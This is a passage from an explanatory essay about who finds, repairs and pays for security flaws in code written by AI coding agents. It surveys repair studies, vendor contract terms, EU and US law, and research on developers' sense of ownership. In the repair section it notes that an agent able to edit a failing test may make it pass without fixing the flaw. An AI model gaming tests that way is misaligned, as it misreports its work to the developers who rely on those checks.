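Omar used an agent for the repair, which seems to be usual when an agent also wrote the original code. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) followed 6,774 pull requests written by five agents and merged into popular GitHub projects by July 2025. It compared them with 5,044 merged pull requests written by people in the same set of projects.

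For each merged change, the researchers looked for later changes that might have repaired it. A candidate had to be merged within 30 days, be classified as a fix and change at least one of the same files, not counting files such as changelogs that nearly every change touches. The researchers then used a language model to judge whether each candidate corrected the earlier change. One researcher checked samples of the model's decisions and found that 90% of the changes it had identified as fixes were correctly identified.

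Of the 4,505 agent changes that could be followed for the full 30 days, 22.9% had a candidate fix but only 4.5% had a confirmed one. Over a shared period, 3.68% of agents' changes and 2.34% of people's had a confirmed fix. Within the same projects, the odds of a confirmed fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes, with a 95% interval from 1.10 to 2.39. So agents' changes probably needed more fixing, but the size of the difference is uncertain. These figures cover bugs of all kinds, and the 30-day limit would exclude the invoice flaw, which took four months to surface.

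The same agent wrote 69.6% of the confirmed fixes to agents' work, people wrote 27.4%, and other agents or bots wrote 3.0%. The share varied a lot by product:

| Who wrote the original change | Confirmed fixes | Same agent wrote the fix | A person wrote the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 125 | 59.2% | 38.4% |
| Devin | 88 | 72.7% | 23.9% |
| GitHub Copilot | 40 | 95.0% | 5.0% |
| Cursor | 8 | 87.5% | 0% |
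| Claude Code | 2 | 0% | 50.0% |
| People | 110 | – | 89.1% |

People did little of the visible coding in the agents' fixes. Excluding Codex, whose commits are rarely marked as written by an agent, agents wrote an average of 87.4% of the commits in each fix, and 76.4% of the fixes contained only agent commits.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues conclude that agents mostly finish their own work. They compare the 69.6% with older studies in which developers repaired 55.7% of their own single-statement bugs, 46% of 8,033 bugs found by fuzzing (feeding a program large amounts of generated input to make it fail), and about half of the fixed issues that earlier shortcuts had caused.

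The comparison is misleading because the older studies followed individual people, while this one followed products. If Nadia's Copilot made a mistake and Omar's Copilot repaired it, the study would count that as the same agent returning, even though Omar had never seen the code. The human figure comparable to 69.6% is the 89.1% of people's changes that were fixed by a person, whether or not it was the same person. Projects may also tend to use only one agent. When an agent or bot repaired an agent's change, it was the same product about 96% of the time, as one would expect if projects usually had no other agent.

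The study didn't track who accepted the original pull request, who noticed the bug or who asked the agent for the repair, so it doesn't show whether the person who merged a change comes back to fix it. A 95% self-repair rate could result from one maintainer following every change or from a series of unrelated people requesting repairs.

The number of commits in an agent's change could help a team decide which merged changes to watch. Between two agent changes in the same project that touched the same number of files, the one with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix. Half of the fixes made within 30 days came in the first week, so a team could recheck agent changes with many commits a few days after merging them. This wouldn't have caught the flaw in the invoice download, because the agent completed that task without difficulty.

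Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also raise a problem that the repair rate doesn't show. When a developer leaves a human team, an experienced colleague often takes over their code. If an agent writes the code and then repairs it, Nadia's successor may have no colleague with experience of that code to ask.

### Whether agents' repairs work

An agent's repair can fully or partly remove the flaw, or add a new one. In *Securing AI-Generated Code*, Surikov (2026) had four Claude models write short Python programs for 26 tasks covering nine types of weakness. A second model looked for flaws, and the original model then revised its code using those findings, examples of similar vulnerabilities and advice on fixing them. Two scanners checked each program before and after the revision. Each model completed all 26 tasks ten times in each of two versions of the experiment.

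The revisions reduced the average number of scanner findings per program by 42%, or by 57% when the model also received the scanners' original warnings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best result. With the warnings included, the share of its programs with no findings rose from 46.9% to 75.4%, so about a quarter still had at least one.

Between 15% and 22% of the revisions, depending on the model and the version of the experiment, introduced a type of scanner finding that the program didn't have before. These percentages are of all the programs, including those that had no findings at the start.

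Surikov checked that the revised programs were valid Python and scanned them for flaws, but didn't test whether they still worked as intended. A model could have scored well by deleting the feature that contained the flaw. The scanners could also have missed flaws or flagged harmless code, and short programs written to order are easier to repair than a product with customers. The experiment gives a good reason to rescan after every repair, but its percentages won't apply to real projects.

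The wrong finding in the scan of curl shows how a false report can lead to a harmful repair. The report flagged safe code as the mistake and recommended replacing it with a worse version, which Stenberg said would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. A maintainer who trusted the scanner because 41 of its other findings were useful could have merged the change.

Outside contributors create more checking work. Some people who send AI-assisted changes to curl answer questions by pasting in long generated explanations, which makes Stenberg suspect they don't understand what their agent produced. Curl now allows each contributor only two open pull requests at a time, whether or not they use AI.

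For the invoice repair, Omar would need at least these tests:

| Test | A bad repair it would catch |
|---|---|
| A clinic can't download another clinic's invoice | The flaw is still there |
| A clinic can still download its own | The repair blocks everyone |
| An accountant with three clinics can download invoices from all three | The check assumes that each user has one clinic |
| The rule also holds for bulk exports and emailed links | The repair covers only one way to reach an invoice |
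| The rule holds for invoices and accounts that existed before the repair | The repair covers only new records |
| The older tests still pass | The repair breaks another feature |
| A scan finds nothing new | The repair adds a known weakness |

The first test has to fail on the old code. Omar should write at least the first three tests before the agent starts and keep the agent from editing them, because an agent that can change a failing test may get it to pass without repairing the flaw.

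Passing all seven still doesn't show that Omar understands the repair. For high-impact vulnerabilities, *Agents on the Patch Path* suggests that a person write down how the code was vulnerable, which security rule the repair restores and which tests exercise that rule. In the invoice case this takes three sentences. If Omar can't write them without asking the agent, the repair isn't ready to merge.

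The flaw may also need two repairs. A check inside the download function is quick to write and lets the company switch the feature back on. A repair in the shared module that loads invoices is better in the long term, but it affects more of the product and should get a slower review.

### Searching for copies

Looking for the same mistake elsewhere is good practice whoever made it. The search matters more when an agent wrote the code, because agents tend to imitate insecure code they find in a project, as Sun and colleagues showed. At 300 changes a week, the company has merged about 5,000 changes since the invoice function appeared in March, and any agent that read the function could have imitated it.

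The company can start with the changes whose session logs show that the agent read the flawed function. It can then check every function that takes a record's number from a web address, followed by the rest of the agent's work under the same instructions. The search should include any other company products that use the agent. If a person had written the flawed function, the company would have reason to do the first two searches, but rarely to review everything that person had written.

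An agent can do most of this reading in an afternoon, but someone has to confirm each new report it produces. It will probably flag the price list, although the list needs only a login check.

The company should finish the search before it publishes the fix. An attacker who reads in an advisory that invoice downloads lacked a clinic check can try the same attack on appointments and prescriptions. Valsorda is probably right that attackers with their own models depend less on advisories than they used to, but that is another reason to search quickly.

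### Publishing the fix, and the delay that follows

Publication is the only step where agents' involvement has been studied on a large scale. *Agents on the Patch Path* checked the commits cited by the reviewed advisories in GitHub's database for signs of an agent. It found signs in 469 advisories, 431 of them from 2026. In 448, a cited commit credited an agent directly, usually in its message. In the other 21, the cited commit only added an instruction or settings file for an agent. Even in the 448, the agent may have worked on something other than the fix, since advisories also cite tests and release commits.

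The researchers measured the time between each advisory's first publication and GitHub's review. Advisories reach GitHub by two main routes. Some are published on GitHub by the project itself, while others first appear in the National Vulnerability Database.

| Advisories | Share published first on GitHub | Mean delay, GitHub route | Mean delay, national database route | Mean delay overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
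| With signs of an agent | 82.5% | 21.65 days | 23.35 days | 21.95 days |
| Others from the same months | 80.1% | 19.67 days | 18.59 days | 19.45 days |
| July 2022 to August 2025 | 44.3% | 23.79 days | 44.34 days | 35.23 days |

The advisories with signs of an agent waited about 2.5 days longer than others from the same months, but the 95% interval runs from 1.7 days shorter to 7.2 days longer, so there may be no real difference. Compared with the older advisories, they seem to have gained 13.28 days.

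Most of that gain comes from the routes. If the older advisories had been divided between the two routes in the same proportions as the agent-related ones, their average delay would have been

0.825 × 23.79 + 0.175 × 44.34 = 27.39 days

This accounts for 7.84 of the 13.28 days. The change in routes had little to do with agents, since advisories without signs of an agent had made nearly the same shift by 2026.

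The other 5.44 days come from a few extreme delays in the older group, the longest of which was 2,319 days. When the researchers capped every delay at 91.9 days, the longest in the agent group, the older group's average fell to 8.25 days, almost 14 days shorter than the agent group's. The typical older advisory also moved much faster, with a median delay on the GitHub route of 0.4 days, compared with 7.4 days for the agent group.

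Reviews took longer for everyone as the queue grew during 2026, so that slowdown isn't evidence against agents either. For advisories on the GitHub route that showed no signs of an agent, the median delay rose from 0.4 days in January to 41.4 days in September.

The review delay begins when an advisory is published, and by then the fix often exists, so a team whose agent repaired a flaw in ten minutes instead of ten days would have the same delay. The study doesn't measure the time from the first report to the repair, which is where an agent would be most likely to help.

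Because GitHub's automatic alerts depend on reviewed advisories, the delay means that customers who rely on those alerts may hear about a fix weeks after its release. The billing company knows which clinics run their own copy of its software, so it can email them the same day.

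## Contracts and law: who bears the cost

Once the clinics know about the leak, some of them will ask for compensation. The billing company may also have to notify patients, hire lawyers and deal with regulators. The company would like the agent's maker to pay part of these costs, since the agent left out the permission check, but it accepted the maker's terms when it signed up.

### What the agent makers promise

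In *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, Treude (2026) examined 14 policy documents for nine AI coding tools, as they stood in February 2026. The providers generally give users the rights to the generated code and make them responsible for whether it is correct and lawful. The same terms apply whether the user accepted one suggested line or let an agent plan and carry out the whole change. Treude thinks this arrangement was reasonable when a person closely supervised the tool, but doubts that it still fits agents that work mostly alone.

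Several of those documents were consumer terms, which a company wouldn't normally sign. But little changes when the customer is a business, as the terms of three major products show. GitHub's *Terms of Service* have applied to individual Copilot users since April 2026, Anysphere's *Terms of Service* cover its coding tool Cursor, and OpenAI's *Services Agreement* (May 2025 version) is for business customers.

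| | GitHub, individual users | Cursor | OpenAI, business customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must check the code | The user must review, test and validate it | The user evaluates it and bears all the risks | The customer alone is responsible for evaluating it |
| Promise about security | No guarantee that the code is free of vulnerabilities | No guarantee that the code is secure | The service will match its documentation, but the output may be wrong |
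| Most the maker will pay | No amount given, but no payment for lost profits, lost data or indirect losses | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | Twelve months' fees, except in cases such as gross negligence |
| When the customer must cover claims against the maker | Any claim arising from the customer's use, including from code built into products | Misuse, breach of the terms, or inputs that violate someone's rights | Claims about the customer's applications or content, or use that breaks the agreement |

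Suppose the billing company pays its agent's maker $1,000 a month and the leak costs it $500,000. The company could recover at most $6,000 under Cursor's terms and normally at most $12,000 under OpenAI's. To recover even that, it would have to show that the maker had broken a promise, and neither Cursor nor OpenAI promises secure code.

OpenAI's liability cap protects both sides, but it doesn't apply to indemnities, which are promises to cover the cost of legal claims against someone else. If a patient sued OpenAI over a flaw in the billing software, the billing company would have to pay OpenAI's damages and legal fees, with no limit. So even if the patient sued OpenAI because it was richer, the money could still come from the billing company, as long as that company could pay.

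The indemnity Cursor requires from customers is narrower, but a medical billing company could easily trigger it. Cursor's terms forbid customers from sending Anysphere any data covered by HIPAA, the American law on health records. A developer who pasted a patient's invoice into a Cursor conversation while investigating an error would break that rule, and the billing company might then have to cover any resulting claim against Anysphere. OpenAI's agreement also forbids using its services for such data unless the customer has signed a healthcare addendum.

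A large customer can negotiate better terms. If it signs a master services agreement with Anysphere, for example, that agreement replaces the public terms. The customer could ask for a higher liability cap or a promise that the agent will meet a security standard, though a company with 20 developers would probably have little bargaining power.

Makers have also started to write terms for agents that act without step-by-step direction. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, make users responsible for what its Dots (personal agents) and "related agentic features" do on their behalf, and for supervising them in a way that suits the task. The separate section on Codex is a single sentence warning that generated code may be subject to other people's licenses.

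### Copyright cover doesn't pay for a leak

If someone alleges that code generated by OpenAI's models infringes their copyright or other intellectual property, OpenAI will defend the customer and pay the damages, with no cap under the 2025 agreement. This protection applies to customers who use the API or the Enterprise, Edu or Healthcare version of ChatGPT. It doesn't cover security flaws, because a flaw such as a missing permission check doesn't infringe anyone's intellectual property. A company told that "the vendor indemnifies us for the output" might assume otherwise.

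Even the copyright cover has six exclusions. One applies if the customer ignored or switched off OpenAI's safety or filtering features, and another if the customer modified the output or combined it with products from elsewhere. Read literally, the second could exclude most code in a finished product, since companies nearly always edit generated code or join it to other software. A customer relying on the indemnity should ask OpenAI how this exclusion applies to ordinary development.

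The difference between copyright and security is harder to justify when a model reproduces code from memory. Wu and colleagues found that agents sometimes reproduce a public program's original code, including its vulnerability. If the program's author sued for copyright infringement, OpenAI might have to pay. If an attacker exploited the vulnerability in the same lines, the customer would pay, even though both problems came from the training data.

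### Showing that somebody checked

All three makers leave it to the customer to check the code, so after a leak the billing company may want to prove that it checked. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) compared 18 policy documents from seven providers with the technical documentation of four coding agents, looking for nine steps in the work. Five of them, including review and merging, don't appear in any of the policy documents. The other four, such as approval, appear only in unrelated senses, like written approval of a legal settlement. The duty to check covers the agent's output as a whole, and no document specifies at which step the customer has to do it.

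GitHub's records don't fill this gap. Its audit log, which a company might use in a dispute, shows that somebody submitted a review, but not whether they approved the change or what they examined. The log keeps these events for 180 days. The pull request page shows approvals and keeps them longer, but it doesn't show what Paul considered. A written rule for who may see which invoices, and a test of that rule, would be much better evidence of care.

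Cursor also sells a feature that rates the risk of a pull request and can approve it if the risk is below a threshold the customer has chosen. Suppose it rated the invoice download as low risk and approved it. Under Anysphere's terms, the billing company would still be responsible for evaluating the code, so it would bear the cost of both the agent's mistake and the failed check. Farrag and Saber see no contradiction in contract law, because a customer can delegate a task and remain responsible for it, but the customer is paying for a risk rating that the seller takes no responsibility for.

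GitHub's terms for individuals explicitly require them to review, test and validate output, but Farrag and Saber found no such duty in three documents for volume customers. The omission probably doesn't help those customers much, since the documents don't make GitHub responsible for the code either, and a court could still expect a business to check what it sells. Claims that a document omits something are also easy to get wrong. Later readers refuted five of the study's eight original claims of this kind about vendors' documentation, and the researchers corrected them.

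### The Cyber Resilience Act: reporting and repair

A contract with the agent's maker doesn't change the billing company's duties to a regulator. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act makes manufacturers of hardware and software products sold there responsible for handling vulnerabilities throughout a product's life, as NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains. A manufacturer is a company that sells a product under its own name, even if it had somebody else develop the product. The billing company is therefore still the manufacturer when an agent writes the code.

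The reporting duties began on September 11, 2026. They apply when a manufacturer learns that a malicious actor is exploiting a vulnerability in its product, and according to ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), the manufacturer then has to send:

- an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware
- a fuller notification with an initial assessment within 72 hours of becoming aware
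- a final report no later than 14 days after a repair or other corrective measure is available

The reports go through a single online platform to the national security response team, which normally passes them to its counterparts in other EU countries where the product is available. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, runs the platform and also receives the reports. Severe security incidents must be reported too, and the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification.

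The bookkeeper's typing mistake wouldn't trigger the reporting deadlines, because it wasn't an attack. But suppose Ines, the security engineer, finds at 11:00 on Monday that one account downloaded 400 strangers' invoices in an hour. If she concludes that this was an attack, the early warning is due by 11:00 on Tuesday and the fuller notification by 11:00 on Thursday. The company can't wait to report until it knows whether Nadia or the agent caused the flaw, which may take longer to trace.

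The act applies to products, so it generally doesn't cover a service that customers use only through a web browser. The billing company's duties would mainly cover the copies that clinics run on their own machines, and any online functions those copies need. A coding agent that people install is also a product, with its own manufacturer. The agent's maker has to report a flaw in the agent itself if attackers exploit it, but the billing company has to report an exploited flaw in an invoice function that the agent wrote, because that function is part of the billing company's product.

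Most of the other duties apply from December 11, 2027, according to *Get Ready* (2026), a guide from the law firm Skadden. They include secure design, a risk assessment and security updates, normally for at least five years, according to Kemper's *When the Vibes Are Off* (2025). Kemper warns that companies could have an agent write the required documents without doing the work they describe. A risk assessment generated from the invoice code would probably describe the login check accurately and overlook the missing clinic check, as Paul did. Kemper also wrote that nobody could find vulnerabilities by prompting a model, which curl's experience in 2026 contradicts, but the warning about paperwork still holds.

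The act places lighter duties on open-source projects. Volunteers who publish code without doing business with it are not manufacturers. The act has a separate category for open-source stewards, organizations such as foundations that support open-source software intended for commercial use. Stewards must report exploited vulnerabilities only to the extent that they help develop the product, and this duty starts on December 11, 2027, according to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*. NCSC Ireland's statement that "all entities" must now report is therefore too broad. A company that uses an open-source component in its product is still responsible for the finished product, whether a volunteer or the volunteer's agent wrote the component.

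Under the act as adopted in 2024, fines for breaking the main security or reporting duties can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. None of that money goes to the clinics or their patients, who need another legal basis to claim compensation.

### The Product Liability Directive: compensation for injury

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive lets injured people claim compensation from a manufacturer without proving that it was careless. They must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. The directive explicitly treats software as a product. As adopted in 2024, it applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, through national laws that each member state must pass. Older products remain under the rules from 1985.

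A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider relevant cybersecurity requirements when they decide this. Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when they sold the product, but not if it comes from a missing security update that they could have supplied.

The directive also prevents a manufacturer from using contract terms to exclude or reduce this liability to an injured person. If the technical evidence is very difficult, a court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the damage. It can also order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, which for the billing company could include the session log that recorded Nadia's request.

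These strong rules would help few people in the invoice case. Only individuals can claim, so the clinics can't. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to private property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Copying a bill doesn't destroy or corrupt it, and a loss of privacy isn't enough on its own. A patient who developed a recognized psychological illness after strangers learned of a diagnosis might have a claim, but most other patients would have to rely on data protection law.

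Most noncommercial open-source software is exempt. It is less clear whether an agent's maker would be liable. An agent is software, so it can be a product, but the patient's injury would come from the billing program. According to the directive's introductory text, source code alone isn't a product, which would make it harder to treat the generated function as a defective component supplied by the agent's maker. A patient could still argue that the agent itself was defective because it wrote unsafe code, and a court would have to decide how much safety people can expect from a coding agent.

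### The United States: contracts, negligence and regulators

The United States has no general product-security law like the Cyber Resilience Act, as Kemper notes, so more depends on contracts and industry-specific rules. The clinics would start with their contract with the billing company, which may require reasonable security but probably also caps the company's liability. If that cap is $1 million and the agent maker's liability to the billing company is capped at $12,000, the billing company has to cover the difference itself or through insurance.

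A negligence claim doesn't require a contract. The claimant has to show that the company owed them a duty of care and failed to meet it, and that the failure caused them harm. In many states, courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, especially between businesses that could have dealt with the risk by contract.

Patients face a different obstacle, because the Supreme Court held in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that a risk of future harm isn't enough to claim damages in federal court. The Court let people sue if their inaccurate credit reports had gone to third parties, but not if the reports had stayed in the company's files. Under that reasoning, patients would have a much stronger case if somebody had opened their bills than if the bills had merely been exposed, so the access log could matter more to them than the commit history.

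How the company used its agent could be evidence of carelessness. Delta Air Lines made a similar argument about an ordinary software failure. It sued the security company CrowdStrike for losses of about $500 million after a faulty update crashed millions of Windows computers in July 2024. CrowdStrike argued that its contract limited what it owed. Delta alleged that CrowdStrike hadn't properly tested the update, and in May 2025 a Georgia judge allowed Delta to proceed with a claim of gross negligence, which may get around such a limit. A billing company that let an agent merge changes to medical records with no human review could face a similar claim. If Paul had reviewed the change and missed the flaw, the company could more easily call this an ordinary mistake.

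Regulators can act under laws that don't mention coding agents. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue unfair or deceptive business practices, which can include poor data security, as a federal appeals court confirmed in 2015 in a case against the hotel company Wyndham. If the billing company advertised that an engineer reviewed every change while its repository merged some automatically, the advertisement could be deceptive. Health authorities can also penalize companies that mishandle records for American clinics, although patients can't sue for damages under HIPAA itself.

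### The claims in the invoice leak

Suppose the billing company has clinics in both the EU and the United States, and an attacker downloads thousands of invoices. The main claims would be:

| Who acts | Against whom | Legal basis | Main difficulty | Does AI authorship matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clinic | Billing company | Their contract | The contract may cap damages | Not unless the contract restricts AI use |
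| A European patient | The clinic or billing company | Data protection law | Proving harm and a failure to protect the data | Only as evidence about safeguards |
| A European patient | Billing company | Product Liability Directive | Privacy loss alone doesn't count | No |
| An American patient | Billing company | Negligence | Proving concrete harm and carelessness | Perhaps, if nobody reviewed the code |
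| A European authority | Billing company | Cyber Resilience Act | The software must be a covered product | No |
| An American regulator | Billing company | Consumer protection or health law | Proving a violation of the particular law | Perhaps, if the company misdescribed its review |
| Billing company | Agent's maker | Their contract | No security promise, and a low cap | Yes, but the terms block most of the claim |
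| A patient | Agent's maker | Negligence or product liability | Showing a duty to a stranger, or a defect in the agent | Yes, and the outcome is uncertain |

European data protection law would probably be the most important law for the European patients, because it allows compensation for non-financial harm. Their data was equally exposed whether the attacker exploited a person's mistake or an agent's. The clinics usually decide why and how patient data is used, while the billing company handles it for them. Both have security duties, so a patient might claim against either, and the clinic and the billing company could then argue over how to divide the cost.

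The billing company also can't avoid these claims by treating the agent as a separate party. Air Canada made a similar argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), after its website chatbot gave a customer wrong information about fares. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to pay. That decision doesn't bind other courts, but they are unlikely to let a company escape its duties because software did the work instead of an employee.

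AI authorship makes the biggest difference when the agent replaces an outside contractor. A programming firm hired to build the invoice download might also have capped its liability, but its contract would usually have promised professional care. The company could then have argued that a competent programmer would have checked which clinic owned the invoice. The agent's terms include no comparable promise. If the agent replaced an employee's work, the company has lost less, since it would normally have borne the cost of an employee's honest mistake anyway.

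### Should agent makers bear more of the cost?

The main argument for making agent makers pay more is that they control how their agents behave. A maker that trains its agent to ask who may see a record can prevent the same flaw for thousands of customers. Agents also seem to have room to improve, since Sun and colleagues found that models could usually identify their own vulnerabilities when asked but rarely mentioned them otherwise. A maker that had to pay for leaks would have a stronger reason to make its agent raise these problems before the code is merged.

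Customers can't easily create that pressure themselves. Kemper notes that software buyers struggle to judge security and often value other features more, so safer products don't necessarily outsell less secure ones. A billing company choosing between two agents can compare price and speed in an afternoon, but it might not learn for a year which one left out more permission checks.

Makers could also spread the cost of leaks across their customers. Suppose an agent has 100,000 business customers, and one in 1,000 of them loses $500,000 to a leak each year. The losses would total $50 million, or $500 per customer. Most companies could pay $500 a year more easily than the few affected could survive a $500,000 loss.

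The main objection is that the customer controls the circumstances that make a flaw likely or harmful, because it chooses the task, supplies the existing code and decides when to release the result. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, agents' work was much worse when the surrounding code was insecure, and the agent's maker didn't write that code. The same generated function might also be harmless in a staff tool and disastrous on a public website, and the maker often can't know where the code will be used.

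Shifting the cost to the agent's maker could also make customers less careful. If every customer paid the same extra $500, those who reviewed their code would subsidize those who merged it unread. An insurer could also spread the losses, but it could charge more to a company that merges code automatically and runs no security tests. A maker facing large claims might forbid its agent's use in medical software, which would leave small clinics with fewer or more expensive products. A company that runs a freely downloadable model itself may have no paid supplier that could spread the cost among customers.

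These objections are strong against making agent makers pay for every flaw, but weaker when the maker also sells the review that was supposed to catch the flaw. If a product rates a pull request as low risk and approves it, its seller has taken over part of the decision to release the code. It seems fair for the seller to pay part of the cost when the rating was plainly wrong, unless the customer withheld information or set a reckless threshold for approval.

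OpenAI's copyright cover could be a model for a limited security promise. The maker of a coding agent could cover losses up to an agreed amount if the customer kept the agent's security checks on, had a person approve changes to permissions and repaired known vulnerabilities promptly. Both sides would need reliable records to show whether the customer had met those conditions. The price would be hard to set at first because published flaw rates differ widely, but makers could learn from claims across many customers, which a customer with a single leak cannot do.

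The maker and the company would still argue about cases like the invoice download. The maker would point out that Nadia never said clinics should be able to download only their own invoices. The company would reply that a competent programmer asked to build medical billing software would have known this or asked. The company has the better argument, but under the terms these makers offer now, it would still have to pay for the leak.

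## Whether accountability weakens as people write less code

Preventing another leak takes more than paying for this one. Somebody at the billing company has to explain how the permission check went missing and get something changed. The company gave this job to Paul and to Nadia's successor, neither of whom wrote the function. Where agents write most of the code, nearly everyone who has to explain a flaw will be explaining code they didn't write.

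### Three views

On one view, accountability comes with a role, so a new tool doesn't change it. A newspaper editor answers for articles that reporters wrote. Paul answers for the invoice download because he approved it, and he would have the same duty if Nadia had written the code by hand. *It Is Not My Code Anymore* (Camargo, 2026) supports part of this view with an invented case. A language model writes a division by zero, a developer approves it without close attention, and a student can't enroll in a course as a result. The developer's approval doesn't change the fact that the model wrote the faulty expression, but the duties people had determine who should have caught it and who now has to get the student enrolled.

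Critics reply that someone can be formally responsible for code without making it safer. The editor has time to read the articles and knows enough to doubt them. If Paul receives 40 agent pull requests a day, some of them for parts of the product he has never worked on, the company will know whom to call after a leak, but his approval will do little to prevent one.

Others share that doubt and conclude that the organization should be accountable instead. Whoever decides how many reviewers to hire, which folders allow automatic merges and how fast features ship probably affects the number of flaws more than Paul does. Camargo would give quality engineers a central role, with authority to question the whole production process as well as the finished change. The danger is that when the organization is responsible, no individual may be held to account. To avoid that in the invoice leak, a particular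 person, such as the head of engineering, would have to explain why one approval was enough for the downloads folder.

The role view is about who ought to answer for security flaws, so no experiment can refute it. But experiments can help show whether people accept the role and know enough to carry it out.

### Accepting responsibility for code that doesn't feel like one's own

*Whose Code Is It?* (Seo, Deldari and Mentis, 2026) studied 30 people programming with an AI assistant at three levels of autonomy. The assistant offered minimal help at the low level, made substantial suggestions at the medium level, and wrote the complete code at the high level. Everyone worked at all three levels, so the researchers could compare each person's answers across them.

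The more the assistant contributed, the less participants felt that the code belonged to them. They identified with the code about as much at the medium level of assistance as at the low level, but much less at the high level. They felt less responsible for it at the medium and high levels than at the low level, though they still felt some responsibility. They also became less comfortable telling a technical reviewer that the code was theirs. However, they were about equally willing to accept accountability for production systems at every level.

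This is decent support for the role view, since people apparently can stop thinking of code as theirs and still see answering for it as part of their job. But it is easy to agree to be accountable in an experiment, where participants don't have to answer to an affected client. With 30 participants, the average could also look stable despite a modest decline.

In *Delegated Minds*, Rose, Coors and Weinmann (2026) ran an experiment on writing instead of programming and found a closer link between feeling ownership and feeling responsible. People who used AI felt less ownership of the result, and this statistically accounted for the whole drop in how responsible they felt. Participants felt less responsible in both this study and Seo and colleagues', but only Seo and colleagues asked separately about accepting a duty, and people may accept a duty that they no longer feel strongly.

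Whether developers feel responsible may still matter to a company. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite research from before coding agents in which developers said they fixed their own mistakes mainly because they felt responsible for their code. Nadia could sincerely agree that she answers for her agent's work and still take longer to look at a bug report about it than at one about code she wrote herself.

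People may also claim ownership of the wrong part of the work. Participants in *Vibe Coding in Product Teams* (2025) consistently saw responsibility as a human duty, but they gave ownership to whoever had defined the intent and guided the process. By that standard, Nadia owns the invoice download because it was her idea. Owning the idea wouldn't have helped her find the flaw, because it was in something she hadn't thought about.

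Surveys about blame settle little if respondents can hold everyone responsible. *Examining the Use and Impact of an AI Code Assistant* (2024) surveyed IBM employees about an assistant that IBM sells, including who was responsible for keeping copyrighted material out of their code. Of the respondents, 89.2% said that they were, and 96.2% said that the assistant was. If the same people answered both questions, at least 85% named both. The survey concerned copyright rather than security flaws, and an older kind of tool, so it doesn't show whom staff would blame for a leak. A more useful survey would describe a specific leak and ask separately who caused it, who should repair it and who should explain it, allowing one answer to each. It would also ask managers the same questions, since they may answer differently from their staff.

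### Answering for code one can't explain

In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026) gave computer science students three short C programming problems. Of the 55 students in the analysis, 29 could use ChatGPT and 26 could search the web without AI. Afterward, students in the ChatGPT group said that an average of 44.6% of their submitted answers was their own work, compared with 80.8% in the web search group.

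That gap doesn't necessarily show a loss of responsibility, because a student who says ChatGPT wrote about half of their code may be right. Answers in the AI group also varied widely around the 44.6% average. The standard deviation was 39 points on a 100-point scale, so many students must have claimed far more or far less than the average.

The memory results are more worrying for a company that expects people to explain their code. The ChatGPT group scored higher on the problems (89% against 69%) but lower on a quiz about them (41% against 53%). Immediately afterward, 48% of the ChatGPT group could accurately recall one line they had submitted, compared with 85% of the others. Two days later, 41% of the ChatGPT group couldn't recall any line even partly, compared with 4% of the others.

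However, results from students are weak evidence about firms. The students were mostly beginners who worked for 30 minutes with a chat program, which is different from directing an agent in a familiar codebase. Nobody was going to use their code or ask them about it months later. A developer whose job is at stake has more reason to read the code, but also has more code to read and more deadlines. The students also reported how much of the work was theirs, not whether they would take responsibility for it.

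In *More Code, Less Understanding?*, Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues studied 69 people, including 14 professional developers and eight researchers. Each person did one programming task with AI and one without, then answered questions that a language model had written about their code. They could look at the code while answering. The median score was 87.5% with AI and 100% without it. After adjusting for experience, the task and other factors, the researchers estimated that using AI made a correct answer about six percentage points less likely.

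A six-point loss is modest, especially since people using AI also completed more than twice as much of the task. Among only the professionals and researchers, the estimated effect was about the same size but too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. The largest loss came on the task where AI helped most, which asked master's students to write a test suite from scratch. Students averaged 93% on the questions without AI and 55% with it. If the same pattern holds at work, understanding will drop most on the jobs people are most willing to give to an agent.

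Coding agents can do far more of the work than the assistants in these two experiments. *Is This Code Mine?* (Pinto, Freitas and Ribeiro, 2026) studied 18 pairs of students who had a week to build an application with agents. In a survey of 33 of them, 52% said they felt responsible for the code's defects, but 55% said they couldn't modify the code without the agent. Six of the 17 students who felt responsible also said they needed the agent to modify the code. The median student had read 30% of the generated code before committing it.

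Pinto and colleagues could also compare partners within 14 of the pairs. The partner who had made more of the commits usually felt more ownership of the code but didn't report knowing it any better. The comparison is small, and the difference in felt ownership is only just statistically significant. Still, it gives the billing company a good reason not to treat Nadia's sense of ownership as a sign that she could explain the code.

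*I'm Not Reading All of That* (2026) observed software engineers working with a coding agent and found that their mental engagement consistently declined as a task progressed. A developer may therefore pay the least attention near the end, when deciding whether the change is ready.

Together, these studies favor the critics on one point, that people seem to stay willing to answer for code longer than they can explain it. But none of the studies followed a company through a real failure, so they can't show whether a developer who starts out knowing less about the code would know enough after spending two days with it investigating a leak.

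### What code ownership used to predict

Before coding agents, researchers had linked the number of people who change a component to how often it fails. In a 2011 study of Microsoft Windows, Bird and colleagues counted each component's minor contributors, people who had each made less than 5% of its changes. According to a summary by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, that count correlated with failures more strongly than the component's size, its complexity or how much of its code had changed. A likely explanation is that occasional contributors lack the regular owner's knowledge of a component's unwritten rules. Companies could therefore hope to avoid defects by sending changes through the owner.

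In 2015, Foucault and colleagues also found this correlation in open-source projects, but knowing who owned a component added little to what other measures already predicted. Large, busy components may simply attract more contributors and contain more defects, in which case reducing the number of contributors wouldn't help much.

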